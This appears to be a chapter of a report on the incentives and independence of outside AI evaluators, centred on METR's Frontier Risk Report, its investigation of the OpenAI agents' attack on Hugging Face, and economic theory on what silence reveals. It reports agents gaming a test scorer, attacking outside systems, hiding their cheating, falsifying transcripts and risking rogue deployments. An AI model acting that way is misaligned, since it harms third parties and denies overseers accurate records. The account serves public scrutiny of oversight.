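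Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem in a model shortly before release. Objecting publicly has a 20% chance of preventing 10 units of harm, an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 = 2. It also has a 50% chance of losing the evaluator six future engagements with the developer, worth 1 unit each, an expected loss of 0.5 × 6 × 1 = 3. The evaluator therefore does better by staying silent.

Now suppose that a law or contract protects the evaluator's access, and the risk of losing it falls to 5%. The expected loss falls to 0.05 × 6 × 1 = 0.3, well below the expected benefit of speaking, although the model is just as dangerous as before. With these numbers, the evaluator should speak whenever the chance of losing access is below one in three.

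Both calculations assume that a future engagement is worth 1 unit regardless of how the evaluator behaves. But suppose that 0.4 of each unit comes from private advice and published measurements, and the other 0.6 from the possibility that the evaluator will warn the public if it finds something bad enough. An evaluator that always stays silent gives up the 0.6. Its six engagements are then worth 2.4 units in total, and a 50% chance of losing them is an expected loss of only 1.2, so speaking out is the better choice even without protection.

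| Situation | Expected gain from speaking | Expected loss from speaking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected access | 2 | 3 | Stay silent |
| Protected access | 2 | 0.3 | Speak |
| Unprotected access, habitual silence | 2 | 1.2 | Speak |

Here, an evaluator that decides case by case can end up worse off than if it had spoken at the start. Staying silent now while remaining ready to speak later looks best because it keeps all six engagements at their full value of 6, whereas speaking now gives an expected 2 + 3 = 5. If the next case looks the same, the evaluator will reason the same way and stay silent again. If it does this every time, it ends up with 2.4, less than half the expected value of speaking in the first case.

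An evaluator can avoid the trap by publishing in advance which findings would make it object. The developer then knows the terms when it sends the invitation, and the evaluator can't keep putting off its warning until next time. Fixed criteria are therefore useful even if no law enforces them, but they may also lead some developers not to invite the evaluator at all.

The result depends on the numbers. If the objection had a 35% chance of preventing the harm, the expected gain would be 3.5 and the evaluator should speak even if its access were unprotected. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A mistaken objection could delay a useful model and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

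How much the public loses also depends on who would take over the six engagements. If the replacement is equally good, the public loses almost nothing, although the first evaluator loses its work. The public may lose a great deal if the replacement is more compliant. An evaluator that treats its own survival as a benefit to the public will stay silent too often.

### Staff who speak for themselves

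An evaluator can also stay neutral as an institution while its staff give their own opinions. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a report on how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, published an essay the same week, with a note that the opinions were her own and not those of her employer or fellow investigators.

Much of the essay explained facts. The agents had already found a way to get the answers to their tests, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the automated scorer. Cotra had assumed that they attacked to steal the answers. She then gave her own view of the incident's seriousness. Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, she wrote, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also thought that within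 six months, leading AI agents would probably be able to run secretly and persistently inside an AI company. METR could hardly have put this in a joint report, because it was one investigator's forecast and no test could confirm it.

At least one reader seems to have thought that Cotra was predicting a takeover within six months, and she later added an explanation of the steps that might lead to one. Press coverage can also confuse an employee's views with her institution's. Platformer, a technology newsletter, quoted Cotra's essay on what the agents were trying to do and then gave a finding from METR's report. That was harmless because both passages were about facts, but a journalist could as easily present Cotra's forecast as METR's.

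An individual can offer a personal conclusion when an institution avoids giving one, as Cotra did in November on whether Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold. Readers got an answer to an important question but couldn't tell how many people at METR agreed with it.

Chris Painter spoke for METR when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The official hearing notice, *Rogue AI* (Senate Homeland Security Committee, 2026), lists him as METR's president, and METR published his written testimony. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), he began by saying that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had observed from AI systems. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that he told the senators roughly 1,200 agents had joined a shared message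 board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents had also spent days trying to conceal that they were cheating.

*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Painter urged the government and companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and what incidents of unwanted behaviour have occurred. Several senators backed more public reporting of incidents, though the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. This gives some support to Barnes's strategy, because METR was heard and had facts to offer when politicians became interested.

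Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, was blunter at the same hearing, calling the recent incidents "warning shots" and saying that next time "we may not be so lucky". He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and preserving people's ability to inspect models' reasoning. These recommendations apply to the whole industry, so he could make them without saying whether any particular company should release a model.

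The head of an evaluator can't easily speak in a personal capacity. *The White House’s Secret AI Rules* (2026), the think tank CNAS's notice of an August podcast interview, introduced Painter as both METR's president and a CNAS fellow. Even if he had spoken only as a fellow, a developer unhappy with his remarks would still have known that he ran METR.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another witness, had given up inside access altogether. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and partly to speak more freely. He had been a forecaster there, not an outside evaluator, but he faced a similar choice between access and freedom to speak. He told the senators he saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. For a recent view from inside OpenAI,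 he quoted a published statement by one of its researchers.

Cotra kept her access, and her essay was more informative because she had examined the agents' records herself. But staff who stay must follow their employer's confidentiality agreements. They can add opinions to a published report but can't reveal what a developer has removed from it. A developer that dislikes an employee's essay can also stop inviting the employer, so the employer's neutrality gives only limited protection. If METR as a whole believed that a company was about to release a dangerous model, one employee's essay would be a poor substitute for a statement from METR.

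## How has the need for access shaped published reports?

The need for access can affect an evaluator's official reports as well as what its staff write in their own names, but readers seldom learn what was cut or softened. In two reports from 2026, METR disclosed the terms it had agreed with developers and admitted that its wish to keep working with them had influenced its decisions. One report covered the risk from AI agents inside four companies, and the other, written with Redwood Research, covered the attack on Hugging Face.

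Earlier reports also had gaps. In an online comment about METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers couldn't check his claim, but they could see from his list what kind of evidence was missing.

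### The Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. In May, METR reported that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly resistant to security measures.

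METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report about the industry as a whole. Until a company had approved some information for disclosure, it could leave silently for any reason, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company dropped out.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Several details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR still assured readers, in a redaction summary statement at the start of the report, that nothing else important to its conclusions was missing.

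That assurance can be true even if readers are missing information they would want. Suppose one company monitored its agents much less carefully than the other three. METR could write that monitoring was uneven across the industry, and its conclusion would stand, but customers and regulators wouldn't know which company to question. Supporting details also help sceptical readers judge how strong the evidence is, because unlike METR they haven't seen all of it.

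METR sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication, describing this as notice rather than a request for approval. In response, it made only minor edits to correct facts or add information. The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public text, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on its earlier arrangements. But before the draft went out, each company had decided which of its confidential facts METR could use, so the companies could still limit the evidence for METR's argument.

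METR acknowledged that the pilot could not provide robust accountability. It wrote that its work relied on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. The silent exit was one result. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

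A careful editor would probably cut a weak and marginal claim anyway, so these omissions matter only if METR was less strict with claims that favored a company. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss. Companies compete for customers and staff, so a public safety ranking would give the lowest-ranked company a reason to improve, but also a reason to stay out of the next assessment, which METR hoped to run in late 2026.

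METR stood by its claims and conclusions despite these compromises. The companies had no veto over the text, and by METR's account neither the unmarked redactions nor the omitted claims mattered much to its assessment of the risk. Its main conclusion was also unflattering to leading developers, since it implied that they might already have agents capable of escaping their control for a time. But METR applied that conclusion to the industry as a whole, so no single company had particular reason to resent it. METR does sometimes criticise companies by name, and in the same month it publicly called Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate.

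One reader who commented on METR's summary concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," and thought METR had dropped unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. METR said it dropped the claims because they were weak, but it said this in a paragraph about how those relationships had affected its work, so the reader's interpretation is understandable.

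METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the assessment the most rigorous independent one to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may be right, because few outsiders had ever seen so much inside four competing companies. But the claim only compares it with earlier assessments, and METR wanted future ones to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

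### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would work with METR on a third-party assessment of how its models had behaved, The Decoder reported. After that announcement, OpenAI could not have withdrawn unnoticed. OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July 2026, and the results appeared on 26 August.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described those terms in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk, like Cotra, works at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them as a contractor. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth.

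OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the software store the agents later used to communicate, and 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts and Hugging Face's own account supported the end date. The investigators had no mandate to check the start date, and almost everything they read was from 7 July or later. The period excluded similar activity during training, which had begun in May, and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. The investigators also couldn't assess whether the agents had used the same message board to attack other targets, although OpenAI had disclosed compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder.

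Within that window, the investigators could answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had proposed in a post the day before the agreement, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. Three other topics from METR's post were missing:

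- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern;
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour had arisen in training, and how OpenAI could address it.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore examine what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI had been careless.

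They couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, either. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers couldn't use it. METR had urged companies to allow this kind of access, and without it the investigators couldn't test what would have happened under different conditions. Nor could the investigators search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask for data, and what they received improved considerably over the three visits:

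| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Completeness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, rising to about 285 | Too uncertain for confident conclusions; the full message archive arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July |

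On their third visit, Wijk and colleagues learned from the additional transcripts that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. A report based on the first two visits would have missed it.

The investigators still had little time, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, copies of which had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They ran twelve automated searches across the full set of transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches. They thought the work would have been impossible in the time they had without AI.

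### Redactions, edits and future invitations

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Since almost all the evidence was non-public, OpenAI could have removed a great deal.

The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The published report marks many of the cuts.

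One of the smaller cuts shows how a redaction can weaken a report without hiding its conclusion. Wijk and colleagues estimated that 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board was missing because of software resets. Their first calculation gave 7.5%. They considered this too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. Readers therefore have to take the lower figure partly on trust, although a separate check gave a consistent result. The difference is small here, but a similar cut in another report could affect the central estimate.

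OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality. Between 1 and 21 August, the investigators sent it six versions of the report, and OpenAI responded with comments or redactions four times, the last two days before publication. In response, the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. For the Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, the companies saw a single courtesy draft and METR made only minor edits. Several rounds of comments can make a report more accurate, especially on systems that only the company understands, but they also give the company more chances to argue for gentler wording. The earlier drafts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's comments improved the report's accuracy or how much they softened its wording.

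In a footnote, the investigators explained that they had been cautious because METR depends on good relationships with companies and wants them to share information about serious incidents voluntarily. They worried that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after such incidents in future. This concern affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims and conclusions on the questions in scope.

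The worry extended beyond METR's own invitations. If a harsh report led every developer to investigate its next incident alone, the public would know less. But Wijk and colleagues did not say which decisions this concern had changed, whereas METR's Frontier Risk Report had given several examples, including METR's reluctance to contest redactions. Readers of the Hugging Face report can't tell whether the investigators left out a few strong adjectives or a significant criticism.

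### Was the Hugging Face investigation independent?

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website as a message board* (Nolan, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

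David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, objected to METR's relationship with OpenAI. He told Nolan that METR had access entirely at OpenAI's discretion and wanted to stay on good terms with the company. He would have preferred dozens of people from organisations that weren't cultivating a relationship with OpenAI, with as much time and access as they needed. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, made a similar point about evaluators generally, telling Reuters that they know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

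Forum commenters raised many of the same objections. One praised the investigators but argued that OpenAI had received the good publicity of an independent investigation without the scrutiny. This commenter thought that the public should refuse to call the report independent and that the law should require outside investigations of incidents above a certain severity.

Under the definition of independence used here, the critics are right. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the evidence, could redact almost any of it, and could decline to invite the investigators again. Those powers could have changed the findings, even if OpenAI didn't use them that way. But the investigators chose their own methods and drew their own conclusions, so their report is best understood as an outside investigation, though one conducted on OpenAI's terms.

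One reply to the critics is that OpenAI widened access twice. It had planned a single two-day visit. On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue with what they had, as long as they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that the full data would take substantially longer to assemble. In the next draft, the investigators warned that the transcripts probably covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, confirmed the problem and invited the investigators back to see a much fuller set.

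This suggests that evaluators have some bargaining power. A company that has publicly promised an outside investigation has reason to dislike a published warning that the evidence was incomplete, and can get it removed by supplying more evidence. But that only works for gaps the company is willing to fill. The dates and the list of questions stayed the same through all three visits.

The investigators also disclosed the limits prominently. Most of what critics know about the arrangement, including the admission about future invitations, comes from the report itself. Readers can use these disclosures to judge how far to trust the findings, though not to recover the missing findings. And few people read a footnote in a 91-page document, while many will have seen METR thank OpenAI and say that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish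 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If investigators call such terms excellent, a developer can reasonably offer the same ones next time.

The strongest argument for accepting the terms is that the public would otherwise have had only OpenAI's account. Platformer pointed out that the company was not obliged to publish so much detail or to let outsiders in. Forlini found that OpenAI's own 37-page report, released the same day, covered the period before and after the attack and admitted serious monitoring failures, but left out the agents' messages and the prompt they had received. The outside investigators quoted the agents' messages and reasoning, described what the instructions had required, and corrected a widespread misunderstanding of why the agents attacked. However, they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so the public still had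 only the company's word on its monitoring failures.

Whether that justifies the terms depends on what OpenAI would have accepted. If it would have refused anything broader, three people with six days were much better than nobody, but if it would have accepted a longer list of questions to keep METR involved, the investigators gave up too much. Nothing they published settles this, because they described the agreement but not the negotiation.

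### What readers lost

The documented losses to readers are substantial. They got no outside answers about how the main model was trained, how it behaved in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The published text omitted most of the raw quotations that the investigators had selected and some details of the methods. Its emphasis and tone changed after OpenAI commented, and its writers admitted to worrying about future invitations.

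Some forum commenters suspected that the narrow scope was meant to cover up something worse. Another suggested that OpenAI mainly wanted to protect research secrets about its internal model. Either motive could explain why the questions were narrow and outsiders couldn't run the model. A cover-up fits less well with OpenAI handing over more than a thousand transcripts. The company said they were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. A cover-up is still possible, because OpenAI could have been open about only one week.

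Wildeford's comparison is more accurate about the time than about the wreckage. OpenAI said it had encrypted the main model, so somebody with the authority to demand access might still be able to examine it, and most of the records from the week of the attack survived. There is also no direct evidence that METR softened any particular finding to please OpenAI. METR kept its access and was among the embedded evaluators that OpenAI announced in November. This could mean that OpenAI tolerates criticism, or that METR's report was mild enough for OpenAI to accept.

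One of the excluded questions soon proved important. In September, less than two weeks after the reports came out, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a German wiki as a message board, in what appeared to be a similar case. It did so only after Reuters reported the incident. According to Nolan, unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

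This doesn't prove that OpenAI had narrowed the investigation to keep the wiki secret. Wijk and colleagues even hinted at a wider problem in a footnote: according to several OpenAI researchers, the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. But they had no mandate to investigate whether the attack was part of a pattern. Under METR's original list of questions, they could have asked OpenAI about other cases, though the company might not have told them. Casar and another congressman, Pat Ryan, had asked OpenAI about other cases after the Hugging Face attack, and Ryan said it had refused to answer.

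## What can the public infer from an evaluator's silence?

The Hugging Face investigators listed most of what their report left out, but readers have much less information when an evaluator publishes nothing about a model. The evaluator may have found something alarming, but it may also have run out of time, failed to agree terms with the developer, or never tested the model. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied the similar problem of what buyers should conclude when a seller keeps quiet about a product.

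### Why silence can be bad news

Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) argued that buyers should take a seller's silence as a bad sign. Suppose a seller knows how good his product is and can prove it at no cost. He can stay silent but can't lie. If the product were good, he would prove it, so buyers who know all this should assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable.

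*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) uses film studios to explain why silence can imply the worst. Studios usually show a new film to critics before release, but sometimes they don't. Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and studios hide every film below 50 from critics. Filmgoers who understand this expect an unreviewed film to have a quality of 25, the average of the hidden films. Any studio with a film above 25 then does better by showing it to critics. That lowers the average of the hidden films to 12.5, so studios with films above 12.5 show theirs too. If everyone keeps reasoning this way, only the very worst films stay hidden, a process economists call unravelling.

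If unravelling worked for AI, developers would publish outside evaluations without being forced to. Even a developer with a mediocre evaluation would publish it, so that people didn't assume the result was terrible.

But the argument depends on the audience knowing that the information exists and that its holder is free to reveal it. Neither is usually true of AI evaluations. The public often doesn't know that a test took place, and evaluators sign confidentiality agreements. Publishing can also be harmful, for example when the details of a dangerous capability overlap with trade secrets.

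The argument also fits developers better than evaluators. A developer, like the salesman, wants people to think well of its product. An evaluator benefits from that only indirectly, because a satisfied developer may invite it back. An evaluator that didn't care about future invitations might have an incentive to make the product look bad, since alarming results attract more attention than dull ones.

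### When there may be nothing to reveal

Companies disclose less than the theory of unravelling predicts. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers were reluctant to release information such as annual earnings forecasts. Trade secrets weren't a good explanation, because a forecast can move a company's share price without giving competitors anything that would hurt its business.

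Dye answered, in part, that investors may not know whether the manager has a forecast. A manager with a bad forecast can then keep quiet and be mistaken for one who has none.

In the film example, suppose that 25 of every 100 studios finish their film too late to show it to critics. These films are ordinary, with an average quality of 50. Of the other 75 films, studios hide the worst third, which have an average quality of about 17. Filmgoers then face 50 unreviewed films with an average quality of about 33. A studio whose film has a quality of 30 gains by hiding it among the late ones, so the unravelling stops.

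If *p* is the share of studios whose film is late, so that they have nothing to show, the others hide every film that scores below 100 × √*p* / (1 + √*p*). The cut-off is 33 when a quarter of films are late, and still about 9 when only one in a hundred is. A few studios that are silent for a harmless reason therefore make it possible for many more to hide bad films.

An evaluator's silence can be analysed in much the same way. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, finds something bad in 20 of them, and never publishes bad findings. It also leaves some of its good findings unpublished for harmless reasons, such as staff shortages or slow legal review. The chance that an unpublished evaluation contains bad findings depends on how often this happens:

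| Share of good findings left unpublished | Silent cases | Silent cases with bad findings | Chance that silence hides bad findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 10% | 28 | 20 | 71% |
| Half | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 20% |

In the last row, the evaluator never comments on anyone, so the public learns nothing from its silence and the chance of bad findings stays at 20%.

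The evaluator treats bad findings the same way in all four rows. Only its treatment of good findings changes, and this determines whether its silence should worry the public. An evaluator that wants people to notice when something is wrong should therefore publish unremarkable results promptly. A developer with something to hide, however, benefits when many evaluations that found no problems go unpublished.

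Readers of real evaluations don't know how often the evaluator withholds good or bad findings, and they would also need to know how common bad findings are. If only 2 models in 100 had bad findings, and the evaluator withheld all of those and 10% of the good ones, silence would raise the chance of bad findings from 2% to about 17%. That would justify asking questions, but not assuming that the findings were bad.

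Silence can even be good news, as it is from a smoke alarm with a working battery. If an evaluator published every bad finding and only half of its good ones, readers could take its silence to mean that it had found nothing bad, provided they knew that it had tested the model and was free to publish.

### Silence by rule and by choice

An evaluator is silent by rule if it decided before seeing any results that it would say nothing, and silent by choice if it decided afterwards. As long as evaluators follow their rules without exception, only silence by choice can depend on what they found.

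An evaluator's rule of silence can apply to only one kind of statement. For example, an evaluator might never say whether a company should release a model but always publish the model's test scores. Readers would then learn nothing from the lack of a recommendation, but missing scores would suggest that something unusual had happened.

It also matters who decided not to publish. SecureBio needed Anthropic's approval to publish its review of the company's August risk report. If the review had never appeared, the public couldn't have known whether SecureBio had decided against publishing or Anthropic had refused permission. An evaluator bound by a confidential contract may not be free to explain who blocked publication.

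When an evaluator says it won't give an assessment and explains why, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6, readers don't have to guess the reason. If Apollo had said nothing, people might have assumed it had never looked at the model.

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR's rule was not to disclose when a company withdrew. But a company could decide to withdraw after reading METR's private report on it, so its absence from the published report might be a response to what METR had found.

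Suppose that ten companies could have taken part and four appear in the published report. Of the other six, one joined, disliked its private report and left, and five never joined. A reader who knew that one company had left would have a one in six chance of guessing which. Without that knowledge, the reader would have no reason to suspect any of them. If METR had named all five participants at the start, anyone could see which one was missing and ask it why.

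Some companies would probably refuse to join on those terms. A company could also leave for an innocent reason, such as a disagreement about security, and suffer for it. METR could instead publish the number of companies that had left, without naming them. That might not protect a company for long, because there are few leading developers and journalists could ask each one whether it had taken part.

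Silent exits can also affect what readers conclude about the companies that stay. If companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, a report on the rest will make the industry look safer than it is. If exits distorted METR's conclusion about rogue deployments, they probably made it too mild.

### Do people draw the right conclusion?

Even when silence is informative, people may not infer what it implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second player, who then had to guess it. The first player could hide the number but not lie about it. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more if the guess was high.

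If both players reason perfectly, the secret number becomes known, just as film quality does. If no one reveals a number, the average is 3, so players with a 4 or a 5 reveal theirs. The average of the hidden numbers is then 2, so players with a 3 reveal theirs too. Players with a 2 follow for the same reason, and only players with a 1 have no reason to reveal their number. The second player should therefore treat silence as a 1.

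In practice, the first players showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many of the second players weren't suspicious enough when a number was hidden. On average, the first players had accurate beliefs about how the second players would guess, and those beliefs strongly predicted how much they hid. This suggests they understood that hiding a number could benefit them.

Jin and colleagues found this lack of suspicion when players did not get repeated feedback. This is worrying for AI evaluations because the public seldom finds out what an evaluator's silence concealed, so someone who wrongly assumes that an unpublished evaluation was favourable may never be corrected. The game was artificial, though. A regulator or a large customer would have more at stake than the players did, and could ask the developer what the evaluator had found.

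Film audiences seem to make the same mistake when spending their own money. Brown and colleagues collected data on 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States between 2000 and 2009, including 163 that studios had withheld from critics. The withheld films had an average critics' score of about 30 out of 100 and none reached 67, so filmgoers who noticed that a film had no reviews had good reason to skip it.

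Instead, the withheld films earned more than similar films that critics had reviewed. *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found a difference of 10–30%. The later paper also compared withheld films with reviewed ones that studios had been about equally likely to withhold, and found a difference of roughly 35–55%.

Other evidence suggests that audiences had expected better films. Fans rated films withheld from critics about half a point lower on a ten-point scale than reviewed films of comparable quality. The boost in revenue was smaller in foreign markets such as Mexico, where the films usually opened later and people could already read American reviews.

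Brown and colleagues explain this with a model in which people stop reasoning after a few steps. In their example, a filmgoer who thinks studios withhold films from reviewers at random expects an unreviewed film to be average, worth 50. One who thinks a step further expects 25. Many filmgoers may not have thought about it because they hadn't noticed that the reviews were missing. People could also fail to notice that an AI evaluation is missing.

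Studios may have learned to take advantage of this. They withheld about 6% of the films in the main analysis in 2000–2005 and about 18% in 2006–2009. The extra revenue came mostly from the later period, and in the earlier one it was too small to distinguish from chance.

Brown and colleagues warn that none of this proves that withholding a film raises its revenue. Studios choose which films to withhold, and those films may have some other advantage, such as an unusually good trailer. If so, studios would probably exploit it by advertising more, but heavy advertising was associated with lower revenue for withheld films. There is also no evidence on how withholding would affect a good film, because studios never withheld one.

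### When companies announce their own rejections

When an evaluator keeps bad news confidential, the public may learn only what the evaluated company chooses to disclose. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides not to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. The FDA traditionally kept these letters confidential while the drug remained unapproved, so patients and investors had to rely on what the company announced.

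In a 2015 study in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared the letters with the announcements. They reviewed 61 letters the agency sent between August 2008 and June 2013, according to *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015). The companies issued no press release about 11 of these letters, and their press releases about another 13 gave none of the FDA's reasons.

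Companies left out 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and efficacy, according to a summary of the study by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. When the FDA wanted a new clinical trial, companies didn't mention it about 40% of the time. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

Lurie and colleagues did not expect a short press release to cover every point in a letter. Readers can therefore infer little from minor omissions, but a company would struggle to blame lack of space for leaving out extra deaths.

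FDA staff later found that companies were even less open about applications the agency had refused to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) examined 103 of these refusals in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*. Companies had publicly disclosed only 16 of the refusals, and only 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA had given.

An incomplete announcement can mislead people more than no announcement. An investor who reads that the FDA has asked a company for more data may think that is the whole story, while one who hears nothing may call the company to ask what happened. The same risk arises when a developer summarises an outside evaluation in its system card. Readers know an evaluator was involved but cannot tell which findings the developer left out.

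The FDA's own researchers couldn't correct the record for individual drugs. They published their results without identifying the companies or products, so the public learned that drug companies often left out serious problems, but not which ones. METR left readers in a similar position when it chose not to draw comparisons in its Frontier Risk Report.

Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb considered publishing summaries of the letters in 2019 but dropped the idea, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The agency began a broader release on 10 July 2025 with more than 200 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) saw little new in the release because nearly all the letters were already available in the FDA's files on approved drugs. The letters concerned drugs that the FDA later approved, so they were of little use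 to anyone worried about drugs that remained unapproved.

The next release addressed that gap. *FDA Announces Prompt Disclosure of Complete Response Letters, Release of Additional Letters* (Klock, Brossi and colleagues, 2025) dates it to 4 September 2025. The FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. It would remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information but leave in the companies' names.

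If the FDA keeps this promise, companies will gain much less by keeping quiet about a rejection, since anyone can look up the letter. When there is no letter, people can also infer that the FDA probably hasn't rejected the drug. But the policy may not last. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2025), expected a court challenge, partly because of the FDA's own confidentiality regulations.

An AI evaluator would find this policy hard to copy. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States, so it has to keep dealing with the agency even if it hates the publicity. But an AI developer that dislikes an evaluator's publication policy can choose another evaluator, or none.

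### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also mislead people by testing many versions of a model and revealing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused several AI companies of benefiting from this on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of AI models. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score.

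The site's operator, LMArena, let developers test unreleased models privately. Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies had tested several versions this way and withheld the disappointing scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Choosing the best of many scores can make a model look better than it is, even if none of the scores is faked. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and luck typically moves a score up or down by 10 points. On average, the best copy will score about 20 points above its true level. Readers can't tell that luck produced that score unless they also see the other 26.

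LMArena replied that it published a score only for the model a company released, so a company couldn't simply report its highest private score. It said that private testing was open to all developers and that its rules had been public since March 2024. It did not consider it unfair if some companies chose to submit more models than others.

This is a reasonable answer to the problem of luck, because a released model keeps collecting votes and a lucky start should gradually fade. It is less convincing if the 27 versions really differ. A company can then release the one voters like best, perhaps because it is chattier or more flattering, and its high score will last even if the model is no more capable. Testing several versions is normal product development, but readers would interpret the ranking differently if they knew how many versions each company had tested.

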